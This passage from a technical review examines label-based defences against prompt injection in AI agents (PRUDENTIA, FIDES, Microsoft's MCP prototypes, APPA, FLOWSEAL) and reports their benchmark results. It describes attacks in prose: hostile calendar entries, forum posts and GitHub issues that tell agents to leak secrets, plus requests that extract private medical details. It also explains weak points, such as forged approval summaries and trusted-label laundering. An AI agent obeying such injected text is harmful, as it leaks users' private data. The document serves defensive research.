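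The agent needs no human approval if no consequential tool call will follow. In one example from the paper, a user wants a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. PRUDENTIA reads the untrusted calendar entries and email without asking for approval, because it only has to write an answer. The run counts as fully autonomous, but a hostile calendar entry could still change the link in that answer, and checks on tool calls would not catch it.

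These changes are mostly instructions to the model. The label checks stay the same, so the program still stops any call that breaks a policy, and a bad plan leads to extra approvals or a failed task. PRUDENTIA has no equivalent of endorsement for releasing secrets, because Kolluri and colleagues think the decision to share private information depends on the particular call.

The results on AgentDojo, averaged over five runs, depend heavily on the model:

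| Model | Measure | Basic | Basic with checks | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Completion, no approvals (%) | 28.0 | 38.4 | 50.3 | 42.5 |
| | Completion, unlimited approvals (%) | 72.2 | 72.2 | 56.3 | 61.4 |
| | Approval load | 59.4 | 39.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | Completion, no approvals (%) | 24.3 | 35.5 | 50.1 | 59.1 |
| | Completion, unlimited approvals (%) | 62.5 | 62.5 | 64.3 | 69.8 |
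| | Approval load | 48.2 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | Completion, no approvals (%) | 32.8 | 42.5 | 53.2 | 59.4 |
| | Completion, unlimited approvals (%) | 70.1 | 70.1 | 75.7 | 73.2 |
| | Approval load | 48.6 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | Completion, no approvals (%) | 35.1 | 43.4 | 57.1 | 72.7 |
| | Completion, unlimited approvals (%) | 72.3 | 72.3 | 78.9 | 80.0 |
| | Approval load | 52.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 7.3 |

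With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES and completed slightly fewer tasks, though the difference in tasks completed is within the variation between runs. With o3-mini, it completed more tasks without approval but needed only slightly fewer approvals overall. The gain was clearest with GPT-5, the newest of the four models, where PRUDENTIA needed roughly one approval for every 11 completed tasks, compared with one for every two with FIDES.

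Kolluri and colleagues put the GPT-5 figures in an appendix. Their headline claim of up to 9% more tasks completed without approval understates the GPT-5 gain, which is 15.6 points. They also overstate some results in the main text. They report that PRUDENTIA consistently reduces approvals compared with every alternative, but with GPT-4o its approval load was three times that of FIDES, and it completed fewer tasks without approval. They give gains of 9.7 points from adding checks to the basic agent and 10.7 points from then moving to FIDES, without saying that these figures are for o4-mini. With o3-mini the gains were 11.2 and 14.6 points. They also state that checks and FIDES reduce approvals by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, but this fits only the o3-mini results. With o4-mini the factors were 1.4 and 1.3.

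The extra planning raises costs. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost 0.4 cents for the basic planner with checks, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for PRUDENTIA. Kolluri and colleagues did not try to reduce these costs.

### Attacks on web agents

The AgentDojo results for PRUDENTIA come from runs without attacks. To test it under attack, Kolluri and colleagues used WASP, a benchmark for agents that operate a web browser. The agent has to post a comment or upvote a post on a simulated version of the code-sharing site GitLab or the forum Reddit. The attacker controls the text of a post or a GitLab issue. In one malicious post, the attacker tells the agent that it must change the email address on its account before it can comment. The 21 attacker goals, two user tasks and two ways of presenting the attack combine to make 84 cases.

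Across four models and both sites, attacks hijacked the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases. None hijacked PRUDENTIA, which also needed no human approvals. PRUDENTIA completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent in every comparison. With o3-mini on Reddit, it completed 58.3% of tasks, compared with 25.0% for the basic agent, which the injected instructions often confused.

WASP is an easy test for PRUDENTIA because the agent can do the user's tasks, such as upvoting a post or adding a comment, with all untrusted text hidden. Kolluri and colleagues say that FIDES gets similar results on WASP, so the benchmark provides no evidence that PRUDENTIA's additions help. The attack rates count every case in which the agent left its task, even if the attacker didn't achieve the final goal.

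That distinction is important with newer models. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), Chow, Zhu and colleagues ran WASP with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Attacks diverted unprotected agents in 0% to 52.8% of cases, depending on the model, the site and the agent's tools, but achieved the attacker's goal in at most 5.6%. No attack diverted Chow and colleagues' agent, Baya, which writes a complete program before it visits the site.

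Baya completed 77.8% of 581 ordinary web tasks, compared with 66.7% for an agent that chose its actions step by step with access to the same site functions. An earlier analysis cited by the researchers found that about a fifth of such tasks need a model to interpret text, for example to summarise reviews, but that none need the agent to take new instructions from it. These results suggest that hiding untrusted text is practical for many web tasks, although the researchers had to prepare an interface to each site by hand. Baya cannot handle a request to do whatever an email says, which is the kind of task endorsement is for.

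### When the human is wrong

Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user approves harmless calls and stops harmful ones, but they did not test this with people. The program requests approval when a policy check fails, so an attacker cannot suppress the request but may be able to influence what the user sees. The paper leaves the design of these requests to future work and suggests showing labels and the origin of the data. This is a serious gap, since *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 72% of the time when approval relied on a summary that a malicious page could forge, compared with 78% with no approval step.

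Endorsement lets a single mistake do more damage. If the email with the to-do list also contains a hidden instruction to send files to an attacker, and the user endorses it, the instruction enters the conversation with a trusted label. The program then allows the calls that follow without asking the user. Without endorsement, the user would see a separate request to send the files. The ten-to-one saving therefore depends on the user spotting a problem in the text before the agent acts on it, and the attacker can write that text to look harmless.

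Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, chose the safer side of this trade-off. An approval covers one exact call and changes no labels, so it cannot make later calls easier. The agent can start a temporary copy of itself that reads untrusted text and returns only an answer in a fixed form, which keeps the text from blocking everything afterwards. A user whose to-do list needs ten consequential calls may face ten decisions again, unless the company has set rules that approve some automatically.

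## Trials in working software and the limits others have found

Costa and colleagues could write every label themselves for the benchmark tests. A company that wants the same protection needs its mail servers and code stores to supply the labels, and the program around the model to check them. Microsoft's June 2026 article describes prototypes that do both. It lists Boris Köpf and Santiago Zanella-Béguelin as project leads and Tople as one of eight contributors.

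Microsoft argues in the article that security cannot rest on probabilistic measures alone, and that constantly asking people for approval scales poorly and removes much of the benefit of having an agent. With labels, the program would ask for approval only when it matters, such as when an action would show information to someone who could not see it before.

### A public bug report and a curious colleague

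One of the article's two cases is an attack that researchers had demonstrated on coding assistants about a year earlier. A stranger opens an issue (GitHub's term for a bug report or request) in a public code repository, asking for information from a private repository to be posted in a comment. The assistant can comply because its user can read both repositories, and anyone could then read the comment.

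The issue is labeled "untrusted" and the private code is labeled "private". After the assistant reads both, its context has both labels, and a policy forbids public posts from such a context. An assistant that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can finish its task without asking anyone.

The other case has no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, has written to ask about them. The agent reads both emails, so its reply has the label

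{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

and the program will not send it to Marco without review. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

With a single label for the whole conversation, a reply to Priya would also need review, even if it only thanked her, because Priya is not in {Alex} either. An agent that reads a whole inbox before answering would soon need approval for nearly every reply. It could avoid this by handling each email separately or by keeping the contents in variables.

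### How labels reach the agent

The prototypes use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools on outside servers. The program that runs the agent is the client, and the exchange has four steps:

1. The server sends the client a list of its tools, with a policy attached to each.
2. When a tool returns a result, the server attaches labels to it.
3. The client joins these labels with those already on the context and attaches the outcome to the next tool call.
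4. Before the call runs, a policy engine reads the call and its labels, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person.

Labels and policies are sent in a metadata field that MCP already provides, so clients that don't support them still work. A label can cover a whole call or a single argument. But the client has to rely on the labels it receives, so a malicious server could mark hostile text as trusted.

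Microsoft gives a sample policy for posting to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat service. If the request arose in a trusted context, the call runs. Otherwise, the policy engine looks up the channel's current members and compares them with the people allowed to read the message. If some members aren't allowed to read it, the user sees a request that lists those members.

Because of the order of these tests, a trusted context is enough to share anything with anyone. In Alex's case, a mail policy written this way would stop the leak to Marco only if the emails had made the context untrusted. A company that labelled its own employees' mail as trusted, to reduce interruptions, would lose protection against mistakes the model makes without being attacked.

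### What the prototypes could do

| Component | State in June 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server | Adds labels to results if the client requests them | Gives one label to a whole result and leaves the checking to the client |
| GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent | Has an experimental option that tracks a context label and checks policies | Covers some of the GitHub server's tools and no other servers |
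| Microsoft Agent Framework, a library for building agents | Has a security module with labels, policy checks, variables and a quarantined model | Experimental, and only for the Python language |
| Open-source gateway | Sits between a client and ordinary servers, adding labels and policies | Supports selected tools for Microsoft's workplace data |

Copilot CLI's single context label resembles the basic planner with checks, which completed fewer benchmark tasks than FIDES. Agent Framework includes the variables that accounted for part of that difference. The article leaves for future work PRUDENTIA's main idea, which is to tell the agent about the policies so that it can plan around them.

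The prototypes show that developers can add labels to an existing protocol and to products that people use. The article reports no field measurements of attacks stopped or approvals avoided. Developers could collect some with Agent Framework's dry run, which, according to Microsoft's documentation, tracks labels without blocking anything so that a developer can see what the policies would have stopped. Dry-run records from real workplaces would show how often the checks interrupt ordinary work.

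Tople and the Microsoft engineer Eduard van Valkenburg wrote about the Agent Framework module in Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). In their example, a bug report contains an instruction to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a comment. The model may follow the instruction, and the program lets it read the file. Reading the file makes the context private, and the commenting tool accepts only public data, so the program blocks the comment or asks the user.

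The May post lists several weaknesses. An untrusted issue taints the rest of the run unless the developer explicitly drops it, approval requests are coarse, and the quarantined model can answer only one question at a time. The most serious weakness was that a tool counted as trusted and public if its developer forgot to label it. Tople and van Valkenburg asked developers whether a stricter default would suit them, and Microsoft's documentation now gives "untrusted" as the default for unlabelled tool output. The default for confidentiality is still "public", so if a developer forgets to label a payroll tool, the confidentiality check will not stop the agent from posting salaries.

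### Is a private repository trustworthy?

According to the June article, the GitHub server labels files and issues from private repositories as trusted. GitHub's code is stricter about issues. The version from 18 May, documented in pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), labels them "untrusted" in every repository because an attacker may control their text. That version had labelling rules for four kinds of result. The documentation for a later version on pkg.go.dev lists 17, with a reason for each. Build logs, for example, are untrusted even in private repositories because they repeat text from downloaded software.

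Files and past changes in private repositories do count as trusted because only collaborators can add them. But a collaborator can add text that someone else wrote, such as an outside software library or a customer's message, and any instruction hidden in it then becomes trusted. The server labels a file by its repository's visibility and keeps no record of where the text came from, so if an agent copies a stranger's issue into a private file, the next agent to open that file receives the stranger's text as trusted.

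This would defeat the protection in the public bug report case, because the policy blocks a context that is both private and untrusted, and this one would be private and trusted. A rule against writing files from an untrusted context, like the one in Tople and van Valkenburg's example, would stop the agent from turning untrusted text into trusted text in this way, but it would not stop a careless collaborator. GitHub could instead label all private files as untrusted, but then an agent that had read its own company's code would need approval for every public comment.

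Developers have to make choices like these for each tool. Microsoft explains that to add a tool to the gateway, a developer describes the structure of its results, writes a function that works out their labels, and writes a policy or picks a ready-made one. As a shortcut, the gateway's designers suggest using hints that MCP servers can already attach to tools. A tool that only reads and never contacts the outside world could always run, and one that destroys data could always require review. Another shortcut is to generate cautious labels by assuming that everything in a request may end up in the result. Both shortcuts save work but block more calls.

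### Systems of several agents

Labels spread further when agents pass results to one another. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured the effect in a simulation that contains no language model and no way to relax a label. Most of their tests used 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, divided among five to 20 agents. Some calls fetch sensitive data, and any agent that receives such data keeps the sensitive label for the rest of the task. The measure of harm is

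utility loss = (calls that fetch sensitive data or run under a sensitive label) / (all calls).

The researchers compared each network with an ideal one, in which agents that need each other's results have a direct link and there are no other links. With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing messages through a central agent raised the loss by about 5 percentage points over the ideal, because that agent collected labels and passed them on. A ring of agents raised it by about 3 points. Across nine network layouts, the loss fell as the share of possible direct links present in the network rose, with a rank correlation of −0.96.

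Spreading the work over more agents and giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents also reduced the loss. However, direct links add connections to monitor, and a fully connected network of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 of them. Even the ideal network could not prevent the loss, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers also need safe ways to relax labels.

The measure probably exaggerates the problem, because a call under a sensitive label does not always break a policy. For example, an agent can save a confidential report in a confidential folder. The simulation also leaves out two remedies that Gregory and colleagues cite from Tople's papers: hiding data in variables and keeping only the labels of inputs needed for the answer. Either could slow the spread, but the Microsoft researchers tested them on single agents. PRUDENTIA's endorsements would not help, because they apply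 to untrusted data, not secrets.

### Recovering from a blocked call

Kravchenko and colleagues study what an agent can do after a tainted context has blocked a call. Nothing the agent reads afterwards can unblock the call, so their system, APPA, returns a list of permitted options. These may include approval for a single call, a temporary copy of the agent, or an approved program that strips out personal details.

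APPA also predicts what label a call will produce before running it. This matters when a tool reads a confidential file and emails it in a single call, because checking the context beforehand would find nothing secret. Microsoft's policies can look up information before a call, so one could check who is allowed to read the file, but a developer would have to foresee the need.

Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 trials with three recent models. They used AgentThreatBench, a public set of 24 tasks based on a list of agent risks from the security non-profit OWASP, and Bench-Corp, 20 office scenarios of their own. In half the trials, the agent's instructions encouraged it to obey text it found in data. They compared APPA with two set-ups built from the FIDES module in Agent Framework, one of which also hid untrusted text in variables. The ranges cover all three models and both kinds of instructions:

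| Benchmark | Measure (%) | APPA | FIDES, checks only | FIDES with hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench | Tasks completed | 64.2–76.7 | 55.8–74.2 | 24.2–74.2 |
| | Successful attacks | 0 | 0–30.8 | 0–25.0 |
| Bench-Corp | Tasks completed | 87–91 | 36–45 | 36–46 |
| | Successful attacks | 0 | 26–35 | 27–35 |

Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the policies for the FIDES set-ups, and a fixed rule stops only the attacks it was written to stop. In AgentThreatBench, their checks-only policy did not guard the route from the agent's stored memory to the user, and 103 of 150 attacks on memory succeeded when the instructions encouraged obedience. They state that the results apply to these configurations, not to every possible FIDES policy.

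Bench-Corp also counts any breach of a scenario's rules as a successful attack, even when there is no attacker. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to email a release code to two addresses, although the rules allow only one release. FIDES treats the user as trusted and has no built-in way to limit an action to one use, so it was bound to do badly here.

Part of the gap reflects a limit of Microsoft's software. In a separate check, both FIDES set-ups blocked all 30 deliveries to people who should not receive a record, but also all 30 to people who should. Their policies did not link each record to its permitted readers. Agent Framework's documented labels have three levels of confidentiality and no reader lists, so the labels alone cannot express the rule that protects Alex's reply. The design in the FIDES paper and the gateway both allow such lists.

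The most useful test of recovery compares APPA with reduced versions of itself. With one model, APPA completed 88% of Bench-Corp tasks, compared with 56.5% without temporary copies and 35% without the list of ways forward. No attack succeeded against any version. Microsoft's nearest equivalents are the quarantined model, which cannot work through several steps, and a request for human approval. Tople and van Valkenburg think quarantined agents that take several steps are feasible, but did not include them in the May release.

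Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo, the benchmark behind most of the FIDES results, because its attacks no longer work on newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of the planted instructions in 160 unprotected runs, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. On AgentThreatBench, however, 12% to 14% of attacks still succeeded against unprotected agents with ordinary instructions.

### Leaks without an injection

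FIDES's threat model centres on text that takes over an agent. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, studied outsiders who get private information by making ordinary requests. In their running example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis and Mark's ex-wife Emily wants it. They devised three attacks:

- **A shared page.** Emily creates a document about Mark's care with a blank section for Jane, and the agent fills it in.
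- **A clean-up.** Emily lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the errors. The entries that remain are the true ones.
- **Two channels.** Emily's email asks for a one-word reply when the job is done, while a shared page asks for the details.

One existing defence instructs the model to check identities and get consent before sharing anything. Earlier attacks had extracted at most 3.0% of the private items from an agent with this defence. In 105 scenarios, each run three times, the shared-page attack extracted 52.2%, the clean-up attack 75.6% and the two-channel attack 43.8%. The model often did not recognise that anyone was asking for information, so it did not start the checks.

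Shim and colleagues' own defence, FLOWSEAL, puts the checks in code that intercepts every outgoing call. It cut the three figures to 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%. They write that FIDES would be vulnerable because it leaves enforcement to the model. They did not test FIDES, and their description is wrong because ordinary code makes the check in FIDES, as it does in FLOWSEAL.

With correct labels, FIDES could handle Emily's case much like Marco's in the June article. Mark's record would list its permitted readers, anything the agent wrote after reading it would inherit that list, and the program would block a write to a page that Emily can open. The clean-up attack is harder to anticipate because the agent sends no text. The delete request also inherits the record's label, but the program will block it only if someone has written a policy that treats deleting something on a shared page as sending a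 message to the page's readers.

FLOWSEAL is not fully deterministic, because when an agent that has read private records writes to an unknown recipient, a separate language model decides whether the text reveals any of them. Shim and colleagues also tried a version that blocked all such writes. It leaked 1.3% of items in the shared-page attack, but the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks, whereas it completed 72.4% with the full system. The test was harsh, since every recipient was unknown and the data's owners ignored all requests for permission. FIDES might do better by keeping Mark's record in a variable while the agent answers a harmless question from Emily, if the agent can tell that it does not need the record.
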